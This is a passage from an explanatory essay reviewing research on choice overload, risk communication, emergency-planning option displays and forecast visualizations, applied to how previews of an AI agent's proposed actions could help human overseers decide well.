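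Zhang and Xu think the conflicting results are informative. They reason that extra options bring both benefits and drawbacks. A larger set is more likely to contain something that suits you, but it takes longer to examine and leaves more room for regret. If the benefits dominate in smaller sets and the drawbacks in larger ones, satisfaction rises to a peak and then falls as options are added. Nearly all studies in this field, however, have compared only two set sizes, which is too few to show a peak.

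A simple formula makes the problem visible. It is an illustration and not taken from their paper. Let satisfaction with *n* options be

$$S(n) = a \ln n - c\,n$$

where *a* sets how much people gain from variety and *c* is the cost of examining each option. The peak is at *n* = *a*/*c*. An experimenter who compares six options with 24 measures

$$S(24) - S(6) = a \ln 4 - 18c$$

This is positive if the peak lies above about 13 options, so people whose peak is at 20 will seem to show that more options are better. It is negative if the peak lies below that, so people whose peak is at eight will seem to show overload. If the peak is near 13, the experimenter finds no effect, even though those people would also suffer from too many options.

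Doubling both *a* and *c* in this formula makes the whole curve steeper, which enlarges the difference between six and 24 but can't reverse it, because the peak doesn't move. Zhang and Xu used mathematical analysis and simulations to argue that the observed pattern of contradictory results is likely only if there is a peak and it moves with conditions. They expect familiarity with the options to move the peak towards larger sets and time pressure to move it towards smaller ones.

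This would explain why Scheibehenne and colleagues could not fit one curve to all the experiments. But the fit would also have been poor if the number of options had no effect. Zhang and Xu also relied on existing experiments, so any publication bias in those experiments affects their results too. Their explanation is plausible, and if it is right, there is no point in looking for one best number of options for every overseer. An engineer who reviews database changes every day could handle more options than a manager who reviews one change a year.

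### From shoppers to overseers

Most of these experiments don't test whether a preview should show two options or four, because their smaller set usually has six. One exception is an experiment that Xiaoyang Long and colleagues ran on Alibaba's shopping sites in 2020 and published in 2024. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *As Few as Three Options Can Be Too Many for Online Shoppers*, they used the automatic messages that sellers send to people who have asked about a product but not bought it within five minutes. Each message recommended that product alone or with one, two or three similar ones. More than 1.6 million shoppers saw one of these messages.

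Messages to Alibaba shoppers worked best with two products. With three or four, fewer people clicked and fewer bought, and the drop was larger for expensive items and on working days. The researchers attributed about two-thirds of the lost purchases to people who never started looking. These messages resemble an approval prompt more than the jam table does, because they are short and reach busy people who didn't ask for them. If overseers react in the same way, a third option may do harm mainly by discouraging them from reading the preview at all. Still, an Alibaba shopper could ignore the message without consequence, and a purchase doesn't show that the product was the right one.

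Studies throughout the literature share that last problem. Chernev and colleagues found that four measures of overload work equally well: satisfaction or confidence, regret, putting off the choice, and the likelihood of switching to another option later. None of them measures whether the person chose well. This hardly matters with jam, because the best jam is the one you like, but it matters when supervising an agent, because an overseer can be happy with an option that deletes the wrong folder.

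Misuraca and colleagues report that in experiments with six or 24 mobile phones, people showed overload when the phones had no brand names, but not when they could see names such as Apple or Samsung. The names may have helped people to compare the phones, or may have let them stop comparing. A "recommended" label on one of an agent's options could have either effect. Misuraca and colleagues also describe research by Townsend and Kahn in which people preferred pictures to words but examined large sets of pictures less systematically and chose worse. People might likewise prefer previews made of predicted screenshots, but choose worse when there are many to compare.

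Putting off a choice also has different consequences for an overseer than for a shopper. A shopper who doesn't choose among 24 jams goes home without jam. When an overseer doesn't answer, the result depends on how the agent is set up. If it waits, the task stops, which is harmless for a report due next week but expensive for a payment due tonight. If it goes ahead after a time limit, her silence counts as approval. A researcher would record "no choice" in both cases, even though in the second the agent may have bought a non-refundable flight.

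Choosing a pension fund is closer to supervising AI agents than choosing groceries is, because failing to choose has a cost. Iyengar and colleagues examined the records of about 800,000 American employees whose retirement plans offered between 2 and 59 funds. Participation was highest in plans with fewer than ten funds and fell as the number grew. But the researchers didn't assign the plans at random, so companies with long lists of funds may differ in other ways that keep people from joining.

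Refusing to choose can also be correct. If all four of an agent's options are bad, the overseer should reject them, and a researcher who treated every refusal as a sign of overload would misclassify that sound decision.

### Choices with a right answer

Medical researchers have done experiments in which they could score people's answers. In the 2000s many American doctors used Adjuvant!, an online tool that estimates how much a patient would gain from further treatment after breast cancer surgery. It showed four options as horizontal bars: no further treatment, hormone therapy, chemotherapy, and both therapies. Doctors recommend hormone therapy for women whose tumours respond to hormones, so the remaining decision is usually whether to add chemotherapy.

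Zikmund-Fisher, Fagerlin and Ubel (2008), in *Simpler Risk Graphics Can Improve Understanding of the Incremental Benefit*, gave 1,619 women aged 40 to 74 an online description of such a patient. Each woman saw one of four graphs, which showed either all four options or only the two that include hormone therapy, using either bars or a pictograph (a grid of 100 small rectangles standing for 100 patients). The women then had to say how much chemotherapy would add to hormone therapy.

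The University of Michigan's *Tool designed to help guide breast cancer treatment decisions too complex* reports that 51% of women answered correctly when a bar graph showed four options. Removing two options raised this to 65%, and showing the remaining two in a pictograph raised it to 77%. The median time to answer fell from 42 seconds with the original graph to 28 with the two-option pictograph. Because accuracy rose as well, the shorter time can't mean that the women had given up.

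The gain from removing options makes sense, because a woman who saw all four had to find the one relevant pair out of six before she could subtract one number from the other. But the test somewhat favored the shorter graph, because the question was about only the two options that remained. A woman couldn't have used that graph to compare hormone therapy with no treatment. The researchers also had a solid medical reason for dropping the other options, and an agent that shortens its own list needs an equally good reason.

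People can understand one number and still not make a good decision. *Presenting decision-relevant numerical information to Dutch women aged 50–70*, a 2024 paper on the same kind of treatment, points out that the earlier studies of survival graphs left out side effects, which patients need to weigh against the benefit. The two-option graph made the benefit of chemotherapy clear but didn't help patients understand its side effects.

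Designers may be able to keep every option if they present decisions one at a time. Zikmund-Fisher, Angott and Ubel (2011), in *The benefits of discussing adjuvant therapies one at a time*, asked 1,781 women to consider the same treatments either all at once or as two successive decisions, first about hormone therapy and then about chemotherapy. A systematic review, *Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients*, describes the displays as four pictographs together or two pairs in sequence. The women who made two decisions understood the risks better. Among women who were less good with numbers, only those who made the decisions in turn showed more interest in chemotherapy when its benefit was larger.

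Misuraca and colleagues cite a finding from shopping research that people are more satisfied when they see products together than one after another, which seems to conflict with the cancer study. The two results could both be true, because shoppers who see products one by one have to remember the earlier ones, while the women in the cancer study could see both halves of each comparison at once. Splitting a decision in two probably works only if each part can be decided independently. The sales manager could choose between Wednesday and Thursday and then pick a train or a flight, but that would work badly if the best day depended on whether the train or the flight was running.

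Splitting up a display can help even when the options stay the same. Wallace, Weissler and colleagues (2024), in *Using Separate Single-Outcome Risk Presentations Instead of Integrated Multioutcome Formats Improves Comprehension*, showed 2,242 American adults the risks of several health outcomes over time. People who saw a separate display for each outcome answered 0.58 more questions correctly out of 12 than people who saw the outcomes combined, a modest gain of about five percentage points. Grids of icons made no difference in this experiment, so the success of pictographs in the breast cancer study may not carry over to other tasks.

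Overseers need to choose well as well as understand their options, and Peters, Dieckmann and colleagues (2007) studied both in *Less Is More in Presenting Quality Information to Consumers*. In three experiments, 303 working-age adults chose between hospitals. In the first, people who got less information understood the important facts about cost and quality better and were more likely to choose a higher-quality hospital. In the second, the researchers made only the more important measure easier to evaluate, and again more people chose a better hospital. In the third, they presented numbers so that higher always meant better, as when a table gives survival rates instead of death rates. This also improved both understanding and choices. The benefits were greatest for people with weaker number skills.

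Peters and colleagues simplified the information about the hospitals rather than offering fewer hospitals. This approach fits the results for pencils and MP3 players, where long descriptions made a large set harder to choose from. But simplifying depends on knowing which facts matter. The researchers could decide that quality mattered most and score the choices accordingly, while an agent that shortened a preview in the same way would have to guess what the overseer cares about.

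## Emergency planners comparing simulated results across options

The cancer and hospital researchers mostly made comparison easier by showing people less. Researchers at Indiana University and MITRE, an American non-profit that works for government agencies, instead kept all the options, simulated each one under many conditions, and drew the results so that people could compare them by eye. They began with emergency response, where someone may have to decide within minutes how many fire trucks to send to a fire of unknown size.

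Drury, Klein and colleagues write in *Requirements for Data Mining the Decision Space* that emergency planners need option awareness as well as situation awareness. Option awareness is an understanding of how good the available options are relative to one another, and why. A planner can know where the fire is, who is trapped and which trucks are free, and still not know how many trucks to send. Emergency responders had told the researchers that more situation awareness would lead to better decisions, which the researchers thought was only half right.

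### Many runs for each option

The planner chooses the number of trucks, so each number is an option. She doesn't control the size of the explosion that started the fire, the share of trucks that get through the traffic or the time they take, so these are conditions. A computer simulates each option many times, changing the conditions from run to run. For instance, testing every combination of five explosion sizes, four arrival shares and five arrival times would take 100 runs per option, or 600 for six options.

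Each run gets a score, which in the fire example is its total cost:

$$C = C_{\text{trucks}} + C_{\text{property}} + C_{\text{casualties}} + C_{\text{opportunity}}$$

The casualty cost covers medical care, lost productivity and a value for lives, which comes from insurers' actuarial tables. The opportunity cost arises because a truck sent to this fire can't go to the next one.

Finally, the computer draws one box plot per option. The box covers the middle half of the results, a line across it marks the median, and "whiskers" extend to the best and worst cases. In the researchers' example, the planner can send between zero and five trucks to reach victims on a second-floor awning. Sending one truck has the lowest median, best-case and worst-case costs, while sending too many is expensive.

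Six box plots with five marks each show 30 values, whether they summarise 600 runs or 60,000. Extra conditions therefore add no numbers to read, unlike in the sales manager's table. The planner can also see which box is lowest, so she doesn't have to imagine each option in turn, as Klein's fire commanders did.

More runs don't make the model more accurate, though. If the simulation underestimates how fast fires spread, it does so in all 600 runs, and the boxes will be narrow but too low. They also cover only the conditions that somebody thought to vary.

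### The best option and the robust option

Drury and colleagues want planners to find the robust option, the one whose outcomes are acceptable across the widest range of plausible conditions. A simpler tool would run the model once per option under the most likely conditions and recommend the option with the best result. They warn that this option may turn out badly if conditions differ from the forecast.

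For the sales manager's trip, the train was worth €200 to her, or nothing in a strike, and the flight was worth €120 either way. The train is best under the most likely conditions and is also worth €20 more on average. But if she considers €120 acceptable, the flight is the robust option, because she gets that much whether or not there is a strike. If she needs at least €150, the flight is never acceptable and the train is more robust. An agent that labels one option "robust" is therefore guessing what she would find acceptable, and the safer option may be worth less to her on average.

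In the fire example, the planner faces no such dilemma, because one truck is best on all three measures. *Sympathetic Decisions* (Drury, Klein and colleagues, 2013) gives a harder case, with three options that a display of averages would not distinguish because their average costs are the same. Option 1 has the lowest best-case cost and the highest worst-case cost, while option 2 has the lowest worst-case cost. A planner who fears a disaster would choose option 2. But if she can identify and prevent what went wrong in option 1's worst case, option 1 may be the better choice.

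### Which conditions cause the bad results

A box plot shows how bad the results can get, but not which conditions produce them. This omission matters when comparing two options. Suppose a fire crew can set up in position A or position B, and the cost in thousands of dollars depends on the wind. The table gives invented costs, with one set for A and two possible sets for B.

| Wind | Position A | Position B, first possibility | Position B, second possibility |
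|---|---|---|---|
| From the north | 10 | 12 | 32 |
| None | 20 | 22 | 22 |
| From the south | 30 | 32 | 12 |

Both columns for B contain the same three numbers, so they produce identical box plots. In the first case, A is always $2,000 cheaper, so the planner needn't consider the wind. In the second, B is $18,000 cheaper in a south wind. If the three winds are equally likely, A costs $20,000 on average, but a planner in the second case who checked the wind before choosing would pay $14,000 on average. Checking is worth $6,000 in the second case and nothing in the first, but the planner can't tell from the box plots which case she is in.

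Drury and colleagues describe three levels of option awareness, much like Endsley's levels of situation awareness. At the first, the planner sees which options are more robust. At the second, she understands which conditions make an option turn out well or badly. At the third, she uses that understanding to improve an option or devise a new one. Box plots provide the first level, and the researchers wanted to add the second by letting people explore the individual runs.

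To find the conditions that matter, they used a program that sorts runs into a tree of yes-or-no questions. An expert first decided which costs counted as good, moderate or bad. The program then looked for the condition or choice that best separated those outcomes, split the runs there, and repeated the process within each branch. Their example uses a different emergency, with trucks from two stations, and yields rules such as these:

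- With two trucks or fewer, the outcome is always bad.
- For a small fire, more than two trucks from Station A always give a moderate outcome.
- For a small fire, more than three trucks from Station B that arrive in under seven minutes always give a good outcome.

Unlike a box plot, the third rule shows that Station B is the better choice only if traffic is light. But such rules are easy to misread. When the researchers restated this one as plain advice, they wrote "three or more trucks" from Station B, although the rule requires at least four.

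The researchers wanted the display to work in both directions. A planner could select the bad outcomes and see which conditions caused them, or select a condition she expected and see how each option would turn out. Selecting an expected condition is probably more useful for a person supervising an agent, since she may know something the agent doesn't, such as that the office is closed on Friday. The researchers planned to test these deeper levels with users, but in 2013 they described a later tree display as still untested. The experimental results they cite concern the first level.

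### Better choices and more confidence

Pfaff, Klein, Drury and others published four studies of option awareness together. Medical Xpress' *Emergency response could be faster, better, and more confident with 'option awareness'* (2013) describes one of them, in which participants had to send the correct number of police or fire vehicles to each of 40 simulated emergencies, including fires, riots and burglaries. One group saw only information about the emergency, while the other also saw the likely outcomes of sending each number of vehicles.

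The group that saw the simulated outcomes sent the correct number of vehicles 67% of the time, compared with 42% for the other group, which tended to send too few. People who saw the outcomes were also much more confident and took about as long to decide, even though they had more to read. This is one of the clearer cases where showing several simulated outcomes helped.

The evidence on speed is less consistent. Drury and colleagues write that participants in their 2009 and 2011 experiments made faster, more accurate and more confident decisions, but this study found no real difference in decision time. A 25-percentage-point gain in accuracy would be worthwhile even if decisions took just as long.

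The study also didn't test a plain recommendation, such as "send two trucks". Participants saw either no forecast or a forecast for every option. If the simulation also determined the correct answers, as seems likely, a recommendation based on it would have been right every time, and people who followed it would have done better than the 67%. Showing all the options is useful when the simulation may be wrong or leaves out something the planner knows, but a test in which the simulation is always right can't measure that benefit.

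People with the display were more confident, but they still got a third of the emergencies wrong. If they were just as confident about those, they would have had less reason to check their answers.

The difficulty of the emergencies also matters, because almost any display would look fine in an experiment full of obvious choices. *A principled method of scenario design for testing emergency response decision-making* (Drury, More and colleagues, 2009) explains how the researchers controlled the difficulty of their scenarios before testing their displays. They chose pairs of consequences that point in opposite directions, such as a small fire in a densely inhabited area, where property damage should be low but many people could be hurt. Participants decided faster when the consequences didn't conflict. Anyone testing previews for overseers should control difficulty in a similar way.

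In a team, the most robust option for each person may not be part of the most robust combination. Suppose a fire chief and a police chief are responding to a riot with a burning building. If both send small teams, the worst case costs $60,000. If only the fire chief sends a large team, the crowd blocks the trucks and the worst case costs $75,000. If only the police chief does, it costs $70,000. If both do, the police clear the way and it costs $40,000. Each chief expects the other to send a small team, so each sees a display that favours a small team, and they miss the combination with the lowest worst-case cost. The same could happen to two managers who approve different parts of an agent's work on separate screens.

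Working emergency staff used two such displays in October 2012, during a week-long exercise that simulated a radiological attack on a university campus. *Sympathetic Decisions* reports observations from the exercise but no measurements of decision quality. One display helped staff choose which public worries to address, based on the level of negative emotion in social media posts. The topics changed so quickly that staff had trouble weighing strong feeling among a few people against milder feeling among many. The other display compared ways of borrowing vehicles from neighbouring areas. Some staff complained of "missing pieces" because the exercise lacked some of their usual systems for checking available resources. The researchers concluded that people need facts about the situation as well as a comparison of options. A preview therefore can't replace the information already in an approval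 prompt.

### The price of a single score

The total cost makes the fire options easy to compare, but it hides what makes up that cost. An option that destroys $300,000 of property and hurts nobody gets the same score as one with $100,000 of damage and injuries priced at $200,000. Many planners would reject the second option immediately. Using the score also commits them to the insurers' valuation of a life, even if they disagree with it.

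Drury and colleagues would combine the parts only when there is a principled basis for weighting them. Otherwise, they suggest plotting each part separately on a common scale, for example as *z*-scores:

$$z = \frac{x - \text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

Using *z*-scores avoids putting a price on injuries, but it can make a trivial difference look as large as a serious one. If the options differ by hundreds of thousands of dollars in damage but by only one or two bruises, the formula makes both differences look similar in size on the chart. A planner who looked only at the *z*-scores could choose an option that prevents a bruise but causes hundreds of thousands of dollars in additional damage.

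The display for borrowing vehicles used red squares to show when each vehicle would arrive and blue dots to show how much the loan would weaken the area that sent it. In one example, the planner needs 11 fire trucks and can get them in four combinations with the same arrival times. The blue dots show that taking three, four, one and three trucks from the four lenders does the least harm. Staff normally learned about such effects by phoning their counterparts, and they didn't always call everyone. The choice in this example is easy because there are only two measures and the arrival times are equal. If the least harmful loan had been ten minutes slower, the planner would have had to decide whether the reduction in harm justified the delay.

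MITRE's later *Multicriteria Option Comparison Application (MOCA)* (2024) describes a patented method for comparing options on more criteria. The method displays the data for several options under each criterion, ranks the criteria, and derives their weights from the ranking. The user can modify the chart. With a tool like this, the sales manager would only have to rank sleep above or below cost, without deciding that two hours of sleep are worth €60.

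Ranking the criteria doesn't determine their weights, however. Suppose she ranks them as arrival time, cost, sleep, refund and hours spent travelling. One common formula, the rank-order centroid, gives them weights of about 46%, 26%, 16%, 9% and 4%. Another, the rank-sum formula, gives 33%, 27%, 20%, 13% and 7%. If the flight is better on arrival time and refund and the train on the other three, the flight wins by 55% to 45% under the first formula and loses by 47% to 53% under the second, so two agents using different formulas could give her opposite recommendations from the same ranking.

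### Charts for several criteria

If the criteria stay separate, the designer has to fit them all on the screen. *Improving Visualization Design for Effective Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Dy, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2022) compared four kinds of chart. A scatter-plot matrix has a small graph for every pair of criteria. Parallel coordinates use one vertical axis per criterion and draw each option as a line across all of them. A heat map is a table with coloured cells, and a radar chart draws each option as a shape on spokes, one for each criterion.

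All of these can become crowded. A scatter-plot matrix needs 10 graphs for five criteria and 45 for ten. *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front* (2023) points out that parallel coordinates become a tangle of lines when there are many options, though a designer can highlight the best option on each criterion.

Dy and colleagues asked people to pick the best option, and varied the type of chart, the number of options and the number of criteria. Dy writes in *Improving Design Decisions through Data Visualisations* that participants were choosing on behalf of someone else. An employee who supervises an agent often does the same. People decided faster with heat maps, but no chart had a strong advantage in accuracy. People who frequently used charts did better, so training may help.

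The most useful finding for previews is that participants seemed to consider only a limited number of criteria, even when the chart showed more. Adding a sixth criterion may therefore not make the decision more complete, because the overseer may ignore it or use it in place of one that matters more. The evidence for this limit is only suggestive, but it agrees with the older research on shortcuts.

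Dimara, Bezerianos and Dragicevic (2018), in *Conceptual and Methodological Issues in Evaluating Multidimensional Visualizations for Decision Support*, also found little difference between charts. Their participants chose holiday packages using parallel coordinates, a scatter-plot matrix or a table with graphics. Because there is no objectively correct holiday, the researchers checked whether each choice matched the participant's reported preferences. The displays were comparable on most measures, but people decided faster with the table. Dimara and colleagues suggest using decision time as a tie-breaker when accuracy is similar.

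Charts make a bigger difference when people only have to read them. *Visualization Psychology for Eye Tracking Evaluation* (2022) describes an experiment in which people judged the distances between data points. Scatter plots worked well for two dimensions, but people did significantly better with parallel coordinates when there were up to eight. Unlike judging a distance, choosing a holiday requires deciding what matters, which may be why a chart that is easier to read doesn't always lead to a better choice.

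Plain tables may be enough to make people notice criteria they had missed. Oral, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Visualization Support for Early-Career Decision Making*, studied students taking out loans and people looking for jobs. At first, participants focused on immediate, easily counted factors, such as whether they could afford the monthly repayment, and overlooked long-term consequences. With an interactive table that showed the alternatives side by side, they compared more systematically and brought up criteria they had neglected. The studies were small and exploratory and didn't test whether anyone chose a better loan or job. But overseers new to a kind of decision may well start with the same narrow focus.

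### A dashboard for floods and droughts

The most elaborate of these displays is for decisions that unfold over decades. *A pathways analysis dashboard prototype for multi-risk systems* (Schlumberger, Šakić Trogrlić and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulation of the Waal River in the Netherlands, where farmers, towns and shipping companies must all cope with floods and droughts. A pathway is a sequence of measures, such as raising a dike slightly now and a lot more later. The simulation covers 100 years under different climate scenarios, and one sector's measures can help or harm another's.

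The dashboard splits this into four tasks: seeing which pathways exist, comparing how well they perform, seeing when decisions are due, and combining pathways from different sectors. The researchers tested it on 54 people: 13 experts in pathways, 17 people who worked on disaster risk or climate adaptation, and 24 from other fields. Depending on their expertise, participants answered between 71% and 80% of the questions correctly, but non-experts answered only 61% correctly on the task of combining sectors.

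These scores are respectable for difficult material, but they may be slightly inflated because most participants were researchers, the team recruited through its own networks, and only 38 people finished all four tasks. Nobody answered the same questions without the dashboard, so the scores don't show how much it helped. Some errors, though, came from ambiguous questions. Of the 19 people who got one question about long-term measures wrong, 15 had used a definition of "long-term" that the researchers admit was arguably correct.

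The averages also hide the most important result here, that accuracy on the second task varied widely by chart. Each participant saw one of three charts at random and had to find the pathway that was most robust across all the objectives. None of the 13 people who saw parallel coordinates answered correctly. About 30% did with a heat map and 47% with stacked bars, where each objective adds a segment and the shortest bar marks the most robust pathway.

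Stacked bars did best because they showed the objectives already added up. The other charts kept the objectives separate, and the instructions didn't explain how to combine them, so people had to invent a method. In effect, the stacked bars brought back the single score, including somebody's decision about how much each objective should count. But the segments stayed visible, so a farmer could see how much of a bar was lost crops.

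Part of this test also ran with a software bug that could give bars of different lengths to pathways that performed equally well on an objective. Only one of the nine people who used the faulty version found the most robust pathway, compared with eight of the ten who used the repaired one. The groups were small and the researchers didn't assign people to them at random, but a gap this wide would rarely arise by chance. Even in the faulty version, people could see the correct figures by hovering over a bar, and at least one participant noticed that they didn't match the lengths.

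Participants' chart preferences didn't match how well they performed. They said they would use parallel coordinates again for similar problems, although none of them had found the most robust pathway with it. They were less inclined to reuse the stacked bars for this task. Many also said they didn't understand what robustness meant or how the dashboard had calculated it, so designers would first have to explain the term in a preview that sorts an agent's options by robustness.

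## Hurricane tracks, epidemic forecasts and simulated draws

A box plot reduces hundreds of simulated runs to five marks, which makes it quick to read but hides the individual runs. Designers can instead draw the runs on one chart, which forecasters call an ensemble display. The same choice comes up even with a single option. An agent that predicts how much a task will cost could show the overseer one range or several separate predictions. Researchers have compared these approaches using predictions of hurricanes, epidemics, wind and climate.

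### The cone and the tracks

When a hurricane approaches the United States, the National Hurricane Center publishes a map with a cone that starts at the storm and widens because the path gets harder to predict further ahead. The cone's width does not show the storm's size. Forecasters set the width using five years of past forecasts, so that the storm's centre should stay inside the cone about 66% of the time.

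Many people think a hurricane forecast cone shows the storm getting larger. *Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data* (Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr, 2017) compared the cone with an ensemble display that drew possible storm tracks as separate lines. Some of the study's 182 student participants judged how large the storm would be if it reached an oil rig marked on the map. For rigs at the centre of the forecast, people who saw the cone expected the storm to grow by 0.69 of a step more, on a nine-step scale, than people who saw the tracks. Afterwards, 70% of cone viewers agreed that the display showed the hurricane getting larger, compared with 39% of track viewers. In an earlier experiment by Ruginski and colleagues, people who saw a cone expected more damage at later points along the storm's path, while people who saw tracks expected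 less.

The tracks cause a different mistake, in which people expect more damage at a place because a line happens to cross it. In a second experiment, 43 students saw two oil rigs about 100 km apart and chose the one that would suffer more damage. The right answer was always the rig nearer the centre of the forecast, where the tracks are densest. Students chose the farther rig in 12 of 688 trials when a track crossed the nearer one, and in 304 of 688 when a track crossed the farther one. The bias remained in a third experiment that let people answer "equal damage". The lines are only a sample of the paths the storm could take, so a rig between two lines isn't safer than one directly under a line.

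Overseers could easily make both mistakes with previews. If an agent shows its predicted spending as a widening band, an overseer may think spending will grow, when only the uncertainty does. If it shows ten simulated runs and one of them deletes her own folder, she may give that run too much weight. The students had little experience of hurricanes, though; only 3% had been through one. An overseer who sees the same display every day might learn to read it.

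Forecasters can avoid both problems for people who care about only one place. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a system that simulates many complete storms and calculates the chance that winds at a given location will exceed 34, 50 or 64 knots. A homeowner deciding whether to board up her windows needs that number more than the map. An agent could similarly report how many of its simulated runs changed a particular folder, provided it knows which folder the user cares about.

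### How many forecasts to show

During the COVID-19 pandemic, dozens of research groups published competing forecasts of deaths. In *Multiple Forecast Visualizations (MFVs)*, Padilla, Fygenson and colleagues (2022) ran three experiments with 1,299 people to find out how many of these forecasts a chart should include. In the first, 200 Americans each saw 16 charts of real forecasts from November 2021. One chart showed a single median forecast, one showed a 95% confidence interval, and the others showed between two and 15 separate forecasts. Participants rated their trust in each chart from 0 to 100 and predicted whether deaths would rise, fall or stay the same over the next two weeks.

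Deaths fell by 32%. To compare the charts, the researchers scored a predicted fall as −1, no change as 0 and a predicted rise as 1. The table gives some of the results relative to the confidence interval, so a more negative number in the last column means predictions were closer to what happened.

| Chart | Trust, compared with the interval | Predicted trend, compared with the interval |
|---|---|---|
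| Median only | −10.5 | 0.00 |
| 2 forecasts | −35.9 | −0.12 |
| 4 forecasts | −25.3 | +0.05 |
| 5 forecasts | −26.4 | −0.68 |
| 6 forecasts | −22.4 | −0.19 |
| 9 forecasts | −19.5 | −0.54 |
| 15 forecasts | −18.6 | −0.49 |

People trusted the interval chart most and the median chart second, but both were among the charts that led to the worst predictions. When a chart showed several forecasts, trust rose with the number of forecasts and levelled off somewhere between six and nine. Padilla and colleagues suggest this range as a reasonable balance between trust and performance.

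The last column doesn't support showing any particular number of forecasts, however. Four forecasts did no better than the interval, five did best, and six did much worse than five. The number of forecasts can't plausibly explain such jumps. They more likely depended on which forecast the researchers added at each step and whether it pointed up or down. In the second experiment, the researchers chose forecasts that covered about the same range as the interval, and the results were steadier. Every chart with several forecasts beat the interval, and showing more than about six made little difference. But both experiments used forecasts from the same week, and the interval would have looked better if deaths had risen instead.

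The third experiment gives a stronger reason not to judge a display by how much people trust it. The researchers showed 800 people the same interval but told different groups that it was a 25%, 50%, 95% or 99% confidence interval. People trusted the 25% interval highly, even though such an interval should miss the true value three times out of four. An overseer may likewise be comfortable with a neat range from an agent, regardless of its stated reliability.

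People can also decide how many forecasts they need. In *Effects of Forecast Order, Cost, and Risk on Decision Making*, Matzen, Stites and colleagues had 192 people play the operator of a power line in an area at risk of wildfire. If the wind went above 50 miles per hour while the power was on, the line could start a fire. Participants started with one wind forecast, could add up to 19 more by clicking a button, and then left the power on or shut it off. When extra forecasts were free, they looked at about five or six, and at more when the right decision was unclear.

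Other participants had to pay one cent for each extra forecast. They earned ten cents for a correct decision, paid five cents to shut off the power, and lost 25 cents if they left it on and the wind crossed the limit, so shutting off was the better choice whenever the chance of high wind was above one in three. A second forecast was worth a cent, particularly for people whose first forecast was the highest or lowest of the 20, because the next one came from the opposite extreme, but many didn't buy it. In the group that saw the lowest forecast first, those who rarely bought more left the power on in 69% of the trials in which the wind crossed the limit, compared with 34% for the rest of the group.

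The one-cent charge is like the time and attention a preview takes from an overseer. If she has to click to see each further outcome, she may decide based on the first, so the agent's choice of what to show first matters a great deal. She probably won't notice that choice. Only 19 of the 144 people who saw forecasts in a fixed order could describe the order. Matzen and colleagues caution that their online workers were unusually reluctant to spend any of their bonus, and that real grid operators would probably pay for the information.

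### Averages, winners and worst cases

Someone who has read several forecasts must still combine them, and experts disagree about how. In *More Forecasts, More (Decision) Problems*, Sarma, Hedayati and Kay (2025) asked people to decide whether to send blankets to protect alpacas in Peru from the cold. Sending blankets costs $1,000 a night, and not sending them on a freezing night costs $5,000. With a single forecast, blankets are worth sending if the chance of freezing is at least 20%.

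Suppose instead that three forecasters put the chance of frost at 10%, 10% and 30% (figures added for illustration). The average is about 17%, so someone who considers all three equally believable should save the money. Someone who wants the best result under the least favourable forecast should plan for 30% and send the blankets. Decision theorists have defended both rules. The overseer can choose between them if the preview shows all three forecasts without comment, but showing her only the average imposes the first rule.

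In the alpaca experiments, people generally gave the worst-case forecast more weight than the best-case one when the forecasts were evenly spread. When most forecasts clustered near one end, people tended to follow the cluster and discount the outlier. Discounting the outlier is sensible if the forecasts come from independent sources of similar quality, but risky if the outlier comes from the only model that accounts for something important, such as the rail strike in the sales manager's trip.

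Padilla, Fygenson and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Interpretation Strategies for Multiple Forecast Visualizations with Two and Four Forecasts*, ran two experiments with 500 people each. Many participants tried to average the forecasts by eye, but others treated one forecast as the most likely outcome, a "winner-takes-all" approach. Some relied on incidental features of the chart, such as the point where two lines crossed. The charts had only two or four forecasts, so showing fewer forecasts doesn't prevent these habits.

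An average or other summary can also hide a split between outcomes. If an agent's task will take either ten minutes or three hours, depending on whether a server responds, the average of 95 minutes describes neither case. In *Seeing Through the Forecast Clutter*, Zou, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed 480 people climate forecasts as either confidence intervals or separate lines and asked them to identify how the forecasts were distributed. People who saw intervals tended to assume that most forecasts lay near the middle, even when they didn't. Those who saw all 22 lines were generally more accurate, by as much as 64 percentage points when the forecasts were evenly spread.

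Cutting the display to nine lines made it harder to recognise forecasts that were evenly spread or split into two groups. In a second experiment, the researchers made some of the nine lines thicker or more solid to mark them as more representative of the full set. This didn't make the overall pattern harder to see, but when the outlying lines were very faint, people underestimated how extreme the outcome could be. So a designer who fades an agent's unlikely outcomes to reduce clutter could hide the one that most needs attention.

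### Outcomes one at a time

Outside the laboratory, people often have to judge risks without stated probabilities. *The psychology and rationality of decisions from experience* (2012) gives the example of deciding whether to back up a hard drive. People base such decisions partly on past experience, and a simulation can supply that kind of experience quickly.

Hogarth and Soyer (2011), in *Sequentially Simulated Outcomes*, tested whether seeing simulated outcomes one at a time helps people with problems that are hard to work out from a description. In one of their two experiments, participants with different amounts of statistical training answered seven well-known probability questions with and without a simulator. Even those with little training gave accurate answers after using it. Soyer explains in *Experiencing Simulated Outcomes* that the design draws on people being very good at registering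 how often things happen when they see them in sequence.

An agent's plan can pose the same problem, because small risks at each step build up, as they did in the five-step forecast. An overseer who watched 50 simulated runs of a plan with five steps, each 90% reliable, would see about 20 failures without needing the formula.

*Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots* (Hullman, Resnick and Adar, 2015) presents simulated draws as an animation. Each frame lasts 0.4 seconds and shows one possible value of each of two uncertain quantities, A and B, as horizontal lines. The viewer estimates how often B is larger by watching how often its line is higher.

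The researchers assigned 288 people to see the animation, error bars (the average with a range around it) or violin plots (shapes that are wider where values are more common). The table shows how far, on average, people's estimates were from the truth, in percentage points.

| Question | Correct answer | Animation | Violin plot | Error bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often is B larger than A? | 59% | 11 | 37 | 38 |
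| The same, with other values | 76% | 13 | 35 | 42 |
| The same, with little variation | 96% | 9 | 45 | 54 |
| The same, when A and B rise and fall together | 85% | 10 | 63 | 60 |
| How often is B the largest of three? | 66% | 14 | 37 | 36 |

The differences are very large. The static charts were so hard to use for this purpose that many people said B was usually smaller, although its average was plainly higher. People did worse with the animation on some questions about a single quantity, such as estimating the average when values varied widely.

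The case where A and B rise and fall together is the most relevant to comparing options. Neither static chart shows whether they do, because each draws A and B separately. The box plots for the two fire crew positions had the same problem, since they could be identical whether the positions did well in the same wind or in opposite winds. Each frame of an animation would show both positions under the same wind, so the planner would see whether A was always slightly cheaper or the cheaper position kept changing.

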